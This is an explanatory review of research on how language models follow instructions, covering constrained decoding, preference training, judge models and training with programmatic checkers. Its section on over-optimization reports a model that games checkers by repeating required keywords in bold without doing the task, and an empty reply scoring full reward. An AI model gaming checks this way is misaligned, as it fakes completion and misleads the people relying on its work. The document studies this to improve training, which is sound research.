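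Longer answers explain much of the loss, since every extra sentence is another chance for a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss on exact form shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. The smaller figure may understate the effect of reasoning, because the comparison leaves out the answers whose length reasoning changed most.

Another proposed cause is attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Li and colleagues found that attention to the words stating the constraints was lower when a model reasoned before answering. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, found that compliance on mathematics problems was lower after longer reasoning traces. Hard problems produce long traces, which could explain the link, so the researchers also lengthened traces artificially by inserting the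 word "Wait" each time a small model was about to stop reasoning. The share of constraints the model met fell steadily as the number of insertions rose from two to eight.

If the distance between the constraint and the answer causes failures, restating the constraint should help. Fu and colleagues repeated it at the end of the reasoning trace, just before the answer. The share of prompts on which Qwen3-32B met every constraint rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, a much larger gain than most prompt changes have produced, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 4.5 points in compliance and lost 9.3 in correctness. This method requires access to the reasoning while the model is writing it, which users of a chat product do not have. These results do not show that repeating a constraint at the end of the prompt works as well.

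Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) found that attention to the constraints was higher in failed answers to mathematics problems than in successful ones. Attention to a constraint may reduce attention to the problem, which would fit the harm from restating. Senthil Kumar also found that an answer could break a constraint even when the trace discussed it at length. For example, a model can still write a comma out of habit after its trace notes that commas are forbidden.

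Models follow instructions about the reasoning itself even less reliably. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open models on requests such as reasoning in a given language or within a given length, and fewer than a quarter of the reasoning traces met the request.

One remedy Li and colleagues tried was to train a small classifier to predict when reasoning would help and use reasoning only then. This brought Llama-3-8B back from 59.0% to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% it reached without reasoning. Having the model review its own reasoning and draft did better in some cases. Qwen2.5-7B reached 74.3% with review, compared with 63.6% without reasoning. But the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B fell from 49.0% without reasoning to 34.9% with review, perhaps because it could not judge its own drafts.

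### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding can guarantee that an output follows a required format, while the techniques so far only make compliance more likely. It can't guarantee compliance with instructions about content. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software checks these tokens against a formal description of the required output, such as a grammar or a JSON schema (a list of the fields that a JSON object must contain). It sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, and selects the next token from them. The output will therefore fit the format if the model finishes it.

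The software does not check whether the content is right. Suppose that the user who wanted a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" asks for a JSON object with one text field named "translation". The output {"translation": "The capital of France is Paris."} satisfies the schema but answers the question in English instead of translating it. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema" and considers it a particular risk in models with fewer than 3 billion weights, for which producing the format is a large part of the work.

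Researchers disagree about whether masking tokens also makes answers worse. Critics argue that a mask can force a model to answer before it has worked through the problem. In an invented example, a model has to decide whether an argument is valid, and the format allows only "yes" or "no". Without the mask, the model would begin with an explanation 90% of the time, "no" 6% and "yes" 4%. The mask removes the explanation, which might have led the model to "yes", and rescales the rest to 60% "no" and 40% "yes".

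*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) relates this distortion to the probability that the allowed tokens had before masking. If that probability is m, the KL divergence between the masked and the original distribution is −log m. In the example, m is 0.1 and the divergence is 2.3. If the allowed tokens had held 90% of the probability, the divergence would be 0.1. The divergence accumulates over the steps of an output, and an early forced choice can lead to a continuation the model would not otherwise have produced.

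*The Hidden Cost* proposes letting the model write a draft without format constraints, then produce the formatted answer with the draft in view. The tokens that the format allows are then likely to have high probability already, so masking out the others changes little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of answers that were both correct and in valid JSON rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion weights, and from 49.4% to 73.9% for one with 1.5 billion.

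*Constrained Decoding* (2026) defends masking by comparing masked and unmasked output with the same prompt and expected format. It finds that masked output matches or beats unmasked output, by as much as 17.4%. The two results can be reconciled, because a free draft changes both what the model may write before it answers and how the software enforces the format. A format that leaves no room for reasoning restricts the model even without masking. Most of the loss in performance therefore seems to come from the format, and a developer can avoid much of it by allowing a draft or putting a reasoning field before the answer field.

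### From one model to another

Developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish guides to prompting their own models, but sound advice about one model may fail on another. Eliav's results don't support a general rule that instructions belong in markdown, or that a model follows them better in the system message. There is better support for using checkers where they exist and for letting the model reason before it has to fit a strict format. But reasoning can help the model meet a word count while making it more likely to get a required closing phrase wrong in the same reply.

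A prompt experiment can show that a change helped one model on one set of tasks, but not that it will help the next model, because models are trained differently and training determines how they respond to prompts. Testing more models helps, but a few models can still agree by chance. If a change were equally likely to help or hurt each model, five models would all change in the same direction one time in sixteen, and Eliav's five come from only three families. A pattern repeated across separately trained families, such as the split that Senthil Kumar found in both Qwen3 and Hunyuan, is stronger evidence, though two families are still few.

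Another limitation is that nearly all these experiments on compliance use constraints that a program can check, because researchers need thousands of scores. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether restating "be tactful" makes a letter more tactful.

To know whether a technique works on a particular model, a developer has to test it on that model, and detecting a small gain takes a large test. By a standard rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 66% to 70%, the size of the gain from repair with ten constraints, requires about 2,200 independently scored replies to each version of the prompt. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number. People usually try a new wording on a dozen examples, which can reveal a collapse like that of Gemini 3.5 Flash with prose, but not a gain of 4 points.

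## Experiments on training with human and model preferences

Unlike prompting experiments, training experiments change a model's weights. Researchers train copies of one model on different data and compare their responses to prompts outside the training set. If the copies differ only in their training data, a consistent difference in how well they follow instructions comes from that data.

### InstructGPT

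OpenAI ran the founding experiment, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, a text-completion model whose largest version has 175 billion weights, and named the trained models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the examples and ranked the outputs. They came mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia and had done well on a screening test that covered spotting sensitive text and ranking outputs. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website, so raters had to infer from the text alone what the customer wanted.

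Training took three steps. First, GPT-3 learned to imitate good responses to about 13,000 prompts through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, raters ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on 31,000 prompts to train the model to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher. This step also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the model got worse at tasks such as translation.

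Raters preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with text meant to make it follow instructions, so good prompting closed part of the gap. Raters also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model of the same size with only supervised training on demonstrations, which is the best evidence that adding training on comparisons helps.

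These percentages measure general preference, not compliance, since a rater may prefer a reply because it is clearer, more polite or more accurate. The famous result about the 1.3-billion-weight model is also about preference, so it doesn't establish that the model followed instructions more often. But raters also answered yes-or-no questions about each output, and two of these bear directly on instruction inconsistency: whether the output failed to follow the correct instruction, and whether it satisfied a constraint stated in the prompt, such as a limit of two paragraphs. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both. Raters also checked for invented content. On tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT invented material 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. In the hallucination survey's terms, this is context inconsistency, a different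 faithfulness error from instruction inconsistency.

The reward model learned from the rankings alone, and only about 26% of its training prompts contained an explicit constraint, not counting the few constraints about safety. It is therefore not surprising that such constraints remained a weakness. Ouyang and colleagues report that performance degraded when a prompt combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or when it asked for a summary in a set number of sentences.

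Another of InstructGPT's failures may come from the guidance given to raters. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about what can be known, and they suspect that raters therefore rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to do the same. They did not test this by retraining with different guidance.

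OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT models as the default for its paying developers, describes their training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Its argument is that this training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training, too little to teach much that was new. If that is right, preference training should help more when a model has the ability to follow an instruction but doesn't use it, such as when it answers a question it was asked to translate, than when it lacks the ability, such as when it can't count its own words.

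### Pairs that differ in one requirement

A general ranking mixes compliance with everything else a rater notices. Developers can instead build pairs in which the preferred reply follows the instruction and the rejected one breaks a single constraint. Take the picnic invitation, which had to be at most 15 words long, contain no commas and end with "See you there." An invented pair might be:

- Preferred: "Join us for a picnic on Friday at noon. See you there."
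- Rejected: "Join us for a picnic on Friday, at noon. See you there."

The two replies have the same words, length and tone, so only the comma can explain the preference. Such a pair suits DPO, whose loss compares the replies' log-probabilities, each a sum of one term per token. The replies are identical up to "Friday", so those terms cancel. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities of "at" and the comma, and of the text that follows each. If two people had written the replies independently, the texts might differ from the first word, and training would also raise the probability of many words in the preferred reply that have nothing to do with commas. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* describes recent variants of DPO that are meant to achieve the same precision by applying preferences to individual tokens.

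A model could learn from the comma pair to avoid commas everywhere, so the training data also need prompts where the preference changes. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024) provides such prompts by generating three system messages for each of about 66,000 user requests, with a response to suit each message. The preferred response is the one written for the system message in the prompt, and the rejected response is one written for a different message. Since the rejected response may be good in itself, the model can't tell the two apart by quality alone and has to use the system message.

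Writing preference pairs by hand takes a lot of work, though some developers still do it. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, describes manually built and labelled pairs for instruction constraints, and gives length control as a representative success. *CARL* (2026), which trains models on planning tasks, uses a method that takes less work. The preferred reply is the model's valid answer to the full prompt, and the rejected reply is what the same model writes when the constraints are removed from the prompt. However, the rejected reply may still meet a constraint by chance. For example, many short invitations contain no commas even without a ban on them, and the model learns nothing about the ban from a pair in which both replies comply. Developers can discard such pairs if they have a checker for the constraint.

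Preference labels can also train a model to follow an instruction that applies throughout a conversation. *LearnLM* (2024), a project to make Google's Gemini models better tutors, opened each conversation with a system message about how to teach and had raters label the model's replies by how closely they followed it. Reinforcement learning on those labels was significantly more effective than SFT, which helped only somewhat. *LearnLM* attributes this to the raters' judgments capturing subtle differences in how a model interprets an instruction over a long conversation. Vague system messages in the SFT data were counterproductive, because the model learned to ignore messages that didn't help it predict the replies.

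The wording of the instructions also matters for preference pairs. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sampled many responses per instruction and looked at the best and worst. A poor or ambiguous instruction limited how good the best response could be, which left less for preference training to reward. They then used reward scores to find weak instructions and had a language model revise them rather than discarding them. Training on the revised data gave broad improvements over the original data across several models and benchmarks. These gains in general alignment are only indirect evidence about compliance, but the mechanism is consistent with an effect there, since a request for "something short" sets no clear point at which a reply becomes too long.

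### Which pairs teach most

*A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested how different the two replies in a preference pair should be, using 48,000 synthetic prompts that combined 23 types of constraint. Checkers scored every response, so the researchers could control the quality of each reply in a pair without relying on anyone's taste. They built some pairs by rejection sampling, which draws several replies to a prompt and selects among them by score. They built others by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds replies in stages and explores different continuations, producing pairs with the same opening, or shared prefix.

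Shared prefixes gave small but consistent improvements and made training more stable in difficult settings. The cancelling terms in the DPO loss would suggest some benefit, but the gains were too small to justify high expectations of closely matched pairs.

The result on contrast gives less support to the single-constraint approach. High-contrast pairs, where one reply is much better than the other, were generally more useful for training than low-contrast pairs, and a mixture of the two often worked best. With five constraints, a pair has high contrast if one reply meets all five and the other meets none, and low contrast if one meets five and the other meets four. The low-contrast pair identifies the fault more exactly, but would usually be less useful on its own. A developer who builds only comma pairs is probably missing some of the benefit.

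Kim and colleagues also found that prompts of moderate difficulty led to better generalization. In the preprint of the same work, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024) specify that the comparison was with overly challenging prompts and that the result held even on more complex tests. One plausible reason is that moderately difficult prompts more often yield both a reply that meets every constraint and one that doesn't. Suppose a developer needs at least one of each and draws eight replies to a prompt. If the model succeeds half the time, the eight replies will contain both 99% of the time. If it succeeds 2% of the time, that falls to 15%, and most prompts will produce no fully compliant reply to prefer.

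### Can judge models supply the preferences?

Where no checker exists, developers often use judge models to decide which of two replies is better. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether those decisions are accurate enough. Its 842 instructions have an average of 5.4 constraints each. They consist of 393 single requests, 202 instructions from multi-turn conversations, and 247 that test whether a reply follows a system message.

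For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight replies. Using a single model for all eight keeps differences in general writing quality small. People or existing checkers then decided whether each reply met each constraint. The researchers ranked one reply above another only if it met every constraint that the other met and at least one more. They did not rank a reply that kept the word limit but used a comma against one that avoided commas but ran too long, because which fault is worse is a matter of opinion. Two annotators had to agree on each comparison before it entered the benchmark, which left 9,145 comparisons. The better reply was also the longer one in 49% of them, so a judge can't score well just by favouring longer replies.

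The judges either marked each constraint on a checklist as met or not, or saw only the instruction and the replies and chose which reply was better overall. The score is Kendall's correlation, which is roughly the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect judge scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a judge that reverses every pair scores −1. The last column below covers examples from IHEval, a test in which the system message and the user's message often conflict. Judges had no checklist for these examples.

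| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist | Conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.161 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.211 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | −0.568 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | −0.474 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 | −0.454 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion weights) | – | 0.133 | −0.489 |

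Leaving ties aside, Gemini-3-Pro's score of 0.609 means it ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 88% for people. Among models trained as reward models rather than general assistants, Skywork did best, at 0.133, or about 57%. Developers use such reward models in training because running them many thousands of times takes little compute.

The judges' main weakness was finding violations. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.91 for recognising constraints that a reply had met and 0.68 for those it had broken. If a judge misses the fault that separates two replies, it will choose between them on some other ground. Judges also did worse on constraints involving style and situation than on those involving numbers and format. Short programs can already check many numbers and formats, so developers most need a judge for style.

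The best of these judges, Gemini-3-Pro, dates from late 2025, and newer models may do better. But judging will also get harder as the models being judged improve. Wen and colleagues found that replies from stronger models were harder to judge, probably because they have fewer faults and are more alike.

The judges did worst on the conflict examples, where 14 of 16 scored below zero. They tended to prefer replies that obeyed the user and violated the system message, although the system message should take priority. The exact scores are uncertain because the subset is small, about a fifth of the 247 system-message instructions. The overall preference is much less uncertain because it appeared in general assistants and specialized reward models from several developers.

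### How a judge's errors reach the trained model

Random errors by a judge weaken the training signal without changing its direction, but if the judge is usually wrong about one kind of case, training favors the wrong replies in those cases. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a judge picks the right reply with frequency q, the reward gap between the right and wrong replies that best fits its choices is log[q/(1 − q)], which is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below.

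Suppose a model obeys the system message in 70% of conflicts before training and β is 0.5. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, the best policy under the learned reward obeys the system message 97% of the time. GLM-4.6's score on the conflict examples corresponds to being right about 22% of the time. With that judge, the same calculation shows obedience falling from 70% to 16%. Collecting more comparisons from the judge would only make the reward model fit the wrong rule more closely.

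Asking a judge several times and taking the majority answer is a common way to improve reliability. With seven votes and a checklist, GLM-4.6's score across the benchmark rose from 0.422 to 0.484. But voting can't correct a consistent error. If each vote is independently right 22% of the time, a majority of seven is right only 5% of the time. Developers may also miss the error if they evaluate the trained model with the same judge, because its score will improve.

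This calculation is a prediction, and real training stops short of the best policy. Wen and colleagues did not train models on the judges' preferences, but they tested a simpler use in which a judge chose the best of eight replies to each of 300 new instructions. The chosen replies met 86% of the constraints with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 80% with Llama-3.1-8B, whose rankings on the benchmark were no better than chance. The gain of about six points from using a good judge is modest, but choosing among eight replies applies much less optimization pressure than a full training run.

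A checklist offers some protection because it already lists which requirements apply. With one, the stronger judges did about as well on system messages as on single requests. But people corrected every checklist in the benchmark by hand. If a developer has a language model write the checklists, the model could make the same mistake at that earlier step.

Another response is to use preferences only where no better training signal exists. *STAIF* (2026) trains in two stages on instructions with an average of 7.8 constraints, of which 47% are soft (subjective) and 53% hard (objective). The first stage uses preferences for the soft constraints, with one preferred and several rejected responses to each instruction. The second uses RL with verifiable rewards for the hard constraints, on the grounds that preference methods give too weak a signal about them. This division makes sense, but it limits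 preference training to the constraints that judge models assess least reliably, so the accuracy of the soft-constraint labels matters even more.

### Instructions unlike those in the training data

Training experiments are good at establishing cause. *AIR* (2025), for example, starts every run from the same 8-billion-parameter model, trains it for one epoch on 30,000 preference pairs with standard DPO, and varies the labels, instructions or response pairs separately. A difference in results then has few explanations other than the part that was changed.

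It is harder to know whether the effect extends to instructions that the training data did not cover. InstructGPT provides some evidence that it does, because the model could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code even though more than 96% of its training data was in English. However, this evidence consists of selected examples, and Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. Their test prompts came from new customers, and a second group of raters who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT about as strongly as those who had. Both checks reduce the risk that the model had merely learned the habits of particular people, but neither tests different kinds of request, because the prompts still came from the same service.

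A comparison with older training data suggests that the kind of request a model is trained on matters a great deal. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks with written instructions. On customers' prompts, raters preferred this model to OpenAI's SFT model only 30% of the time, even though the SFT model was trained on only about 13,000 prompts. Academic collections consist largely of tasks with easily scored answers, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

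Targeted pairs carry a narrower form of the same risk. A model trained on 23 types of constraint may have learned to read constraints carefully, or it may have learned to handle only those 23 types, and testing it on the same types can't distinguish the two. InstructGPT had trouble even with ordinary questions when they contained something rare in its training data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training prompts with false premises, and propose having people search for such failures and add them to the data.

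## Experiments on training with rewards that a program can check

Preference training depends on people or judge models noticing when a reply breaks the instruction, and they often don't. If a short program can check a constraint, a developer can skip comparing replies and reward the model directly for passing, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, named the method and applied it to mathematics and instruction following. Its version keeps the KL penalty of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct reply and 0 for any other.

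The first experiments improved instruction following only slightly. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts combined an ordinary request with constraints of the 25 types in IFEval. The strict IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 82.4% for the model with 8 billion weights and from 82.6% to 83.2% for the model with 70 billion. Some runs of the smaller model reached 84.8% but scored lower on other tests. Later experiments made much larger gains with more varied prompts and a different learning algorithm.

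### From a check to a change in the weights

The picnic invitation from earlier sections had three constraints that code can check: at most 15 words, no commas, and "See you there." at the end. Training attaches such constraints to a request and has the model write several replies. Each checker gives a reply one point or none, and the training program adds up the points. With four invented replies, the result might be:

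| Reply | At most 15 words | No commas | Ending | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Join us for a picnic on Friday at noon. See you there." | met | met | met | 3 | +1 |
| "Hi everyone, please join us for a picnic in the park on Friday at noon." | met | not met | not met | 1 | −1 |
| "Hello all, come to the park on Friday at noon for a picnic with us. See you there." | not met | not met | met | 1 | −1 |
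| "See you there." | met | met | met | 3 | +1 |

The last column comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. GRPO compares each reply with the other replies to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The four rewards have a mean of 2 and each differs from it by 1, so the standard deviation is 1 and the advantages are +1 and −1. Every token in a reply gets the reply's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. A limit on the size of each update and a KL penalty keep the model from changing too fast or too far.

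*Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as that prediction, so it doesn't need a second network, but it needs many replies to each prompt.

All tokens in a reply share one advantage, so the update penalizes the correct ending of the third reply along with its comma. Over many prompts such errors tend to cancel out, because correct endings are more common in high-scoring replies. The fourth reply is a more serious problem, because it contains no invitation but gets the same reward as the real one.

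If every reply in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This often happens when a prompt has many constraints and the reward requires meeting all of them. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) modifies GRPO to keep some training signal in such cases. Before this training, the model fully satisfied fewer than 10% of prompts with four constraints. On prompts with five constraints, the model trained with ordinary GRPO fully satisfied about 12%, and the one trained with the modified version about 20%.

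Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages large when nearly all replies pass or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is then small, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If half of 16 replies pass a pass-or-fail test, each passing reply has an advantage of +1, but if only one passes, its advantage is +3.9. The larger advantage helps the model learn from a rare success, but it also magnifies the effect of a checker passing a bad reply by mistake.

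Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen replies that the model already writes at least occasionally. Models seem to have many such replies. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt, and the share of prompts with at least one success was over 20 points higher than with a single attempt. In mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* found that training made the most common answer among many samples correct more often, but did not increase the chance that at least one sample was right. It concluded that training had made existing good answers more likely without adding new ability. OpenAI made a similar argument about InstructGPT.

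### Constraints the model has not practised

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can follow constraints they were not trained on. Its 300 prompts combine requests from real chatbot conversations with 58 new constraints, each with its own checker. One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. People reviewed every prompt to make sure the constraint suited the request.

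In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, although many far smaller models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's types of constraint. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because they also deliberately chose difficult constraints. Alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, for example, is hard even for a model that takes every instruction into account.

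The training experiments are better evidence. The researchers wrote another 29 constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's. They attached one or more constraints to each of about 60,000 to 100,000 requests, excluded contradictory combinations, and trained with GRPO on 16 replies per prompt. The released Tulu-3-8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench, while the newly trained model scored 92.2 and about 45. The new model started from the version of Tulu that had finished DPO but not yet had any RLVR, so the table compares it with that version.

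| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench: counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench: format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench: choice of words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench: sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

The rise in IFBench scores shows that training on some constraints improves performance on others. How far this improvement generalizes is less clear, because some constraints in the two sets are closely related. IFTrain includes a constraint that requires a palindrome, and IFBench includes one that requires ten. Both sets also include, in almost the same wording, a constraint that requires a keyword at a given position in a given sentence.

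Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the training prompts to find out what helps a model generalize. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training on up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. The range of numbers used in the constraints also affected the results. A model trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. A developer who wants a model to keep to a 50-word limit should therefore train it on many different limits.

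Removing all length constraints or all keyword constraints from training reduced IFEval scores the most, while removing those on letter case or format made almost no difference. The model apparently learned to handle case and format from the rest of the training but needed direct practice in counting words.

Reasoning before the answer seems to help with new constraints. The researchers took a Llama 3.1 model that had only been pre-trained and trained it with a template that asked it to reason first. It scored 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 for the Tulu model, which is also built on Llama 3.1. Its IFEval score of 88.2 was lower than Tulu's. It could also write up to 10,240 tokens per output in training, compared with 2,048 for Tulu, so the starting point, the reasoning and the extra length may each have contributed to the differences.

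### The same prompts with DPO and GRPO

Checkers can also produce preference pairs for DPO. To compare DPO with GRPO, Pyatkin and colleagues collected replies from five models to prompts with up to five constraints. They kept the 31,751 prompts for which they could pair a reply that met every constraint with one that did not. They then trained two versions of Tulu on these prompts with either DPO or GRPO.

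| Starting model and test | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| SFT model, IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| DPO model, IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| DPO model, IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

On IFEval, GRPO was clearly better than DPO, and a second round of DPO lowered the model's score. On IFBench, the GRPO and DPO models differed by only 1.3 points, or about four of the 300 prompts, which could easily be chance.

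The comparison used the same prompts for both methods but different replies. DPO learned from a fixed set of replies written by other models, while GRPO scored new replies from the model throughout training. Using new replies may by itself explain part of the gap. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. The version that kept generating new answers during training ended up scoring much higher than the one that generated them all at the start.

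DPO needs a good reply to every prompt, which also limited the data. The five models met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of the prompts, mostly the easy ones. Of these successful replies, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% to prompts with five. GRPO does not need a good reply in advance, so it can use harder prompts. In the larger experiment, which did not have this requirement, GRPO took the same DPO model to 44.6 on IFBench rather than 30.6. This suggests that the choice of prompts mattered more for new constraints than the choice between DPO and GRPO, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

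### A model that repeats the keywords

One training prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its price to earn the most profit. The shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more for every yuan it takes off the price. A cut of x yuan gives a profit of (40 − x)(20 + 25x), which is highest at 19.6 yuan. The prompt also asks for at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". An over-optimized model repeated those five words in bold and did no calculation.

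This is the problem with the bare "See you there." on a larger scale. The checkers reward the words, the length and the highlighting, and the model found an easy way to supply all three. Some IFTrain constraints may encourage the habit, because they require the model to copy the request instead of answering it.

The damage also appears in average scores. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare replies to general requests with those of a reference model. The Tulu model's score on it fell from 33.5 to 21.3 during the training that raised its IFEval score to 92.2. Its school mathematics and general knowledge scores fell by only one to two points, so the model had mostly kept its abilities but used them less well in ordinary replies.

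Pyatkin and colleagues confirmed this by having GPT-4.1 rate replies to IFEval and IFBench prompts, with the constraints removed from the prompts it saw. It rated the replies from before training higher. The drop on AlpacaEval is more concerning, because its requests do not come with such constraints. A small drop on constrained prompts would not be a concern, because a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet is bound to be a worse summary. Training with checkable rewards does not always lower the AlpacaEval score, since the much lighter RLVR training in *Tulu 3* left it slightly higher, at 34.5.

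### Adding a preference model back

To discourage empty replies, Pyatkin and colleagues combined the checkers with a reward model trained on preferences. If V is the total from the checkers and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is 0 or lower

They chose 7 because it was about the reward model's average score. A reply that meets no constraint can't earn the bonus, even if it reads well.

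Suppose that the reward model scores the three real picnic invitations above 7 and the bare reply "See you there." below 7. The four rewards change from 3, 1, 1 and 3 to 4, 2, 2 and 2.5. The good invitation's advantage rises from +1 to +1.7, and the bare reply's advantage falls from +1 to −0.2. Training now pushes the model slightly away from the bare reply instead of towards it.

| | Before training | Checkers only | Combined reward |
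|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |

The combined reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench remained. That is a large drop, although Pyatkin and colleagues describe the decline in instruction following as slight. Some of the drop may come from the training schedule, since the combined run lasted 1,100 steps with eight replies per prompt, while their runs typically lasted about 2,000 steps with 16.

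*Tulu 3* had advised against combining rewards that a program can check with a reward model's scores, because adding the scores made the results noisier. It tested this on school mathematics, where a correct final answer already shows that the model did the task. Meeting a word count doesn't show this, so a reward model's score can add more information. The combined reward also uses the reward model only to sort replies into better and worse than average, so the model being trained has less to gain from extreme scores.

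### Requirements that need a judge

Many requirements, such as a friendly tone, can't be checked by a program. To handle them, Peng and colleagues' method, VerIF, uses a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check soft constraints such as style, and code to check hard ones (length, format and keywords). A reply gets one point for meeting all the hard constraints and one for meeting all the soft ones, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

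For each of the 22,000 training instructions, a language model looked at an existing reply and described constraints that the reply already met, which avoids impossible combinations. The instructions have 6.2 constraints on average, and about 78% of the constraints are soft.

Before training, Peng and colleagues tested how well each kind of verifier picked the better of two replies on an older benchmark, also called IFBench. When the worse reply broke a hard constraint, code was right 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke a soft constraint, code was right 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Scores this far below 50% suggest that ties counted as errors, but even so, QwQ-32B was a weak judge of soft constraints.

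It still helped in training. The next table shows the results of training Tulu's SFT model with different rewards. The CFBench benchmark covers a broad range of constraint types.

| Reward used in training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 63 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 59 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 73 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 70 |
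| Code for hard, judge for soft | 84.5 | 72 |

The combination did best on IFEval and nearly best on CFBench. It also improved compliance with system messages and with instructions in later turns of a conversation, although the training data contained only single requests in English. The AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues saw a drop. The two experiments started from different versions of Tulu, and the SFT model had more room to improve. But a reward for style and content probably also makes it harder to earn points with a reply of only keywords.

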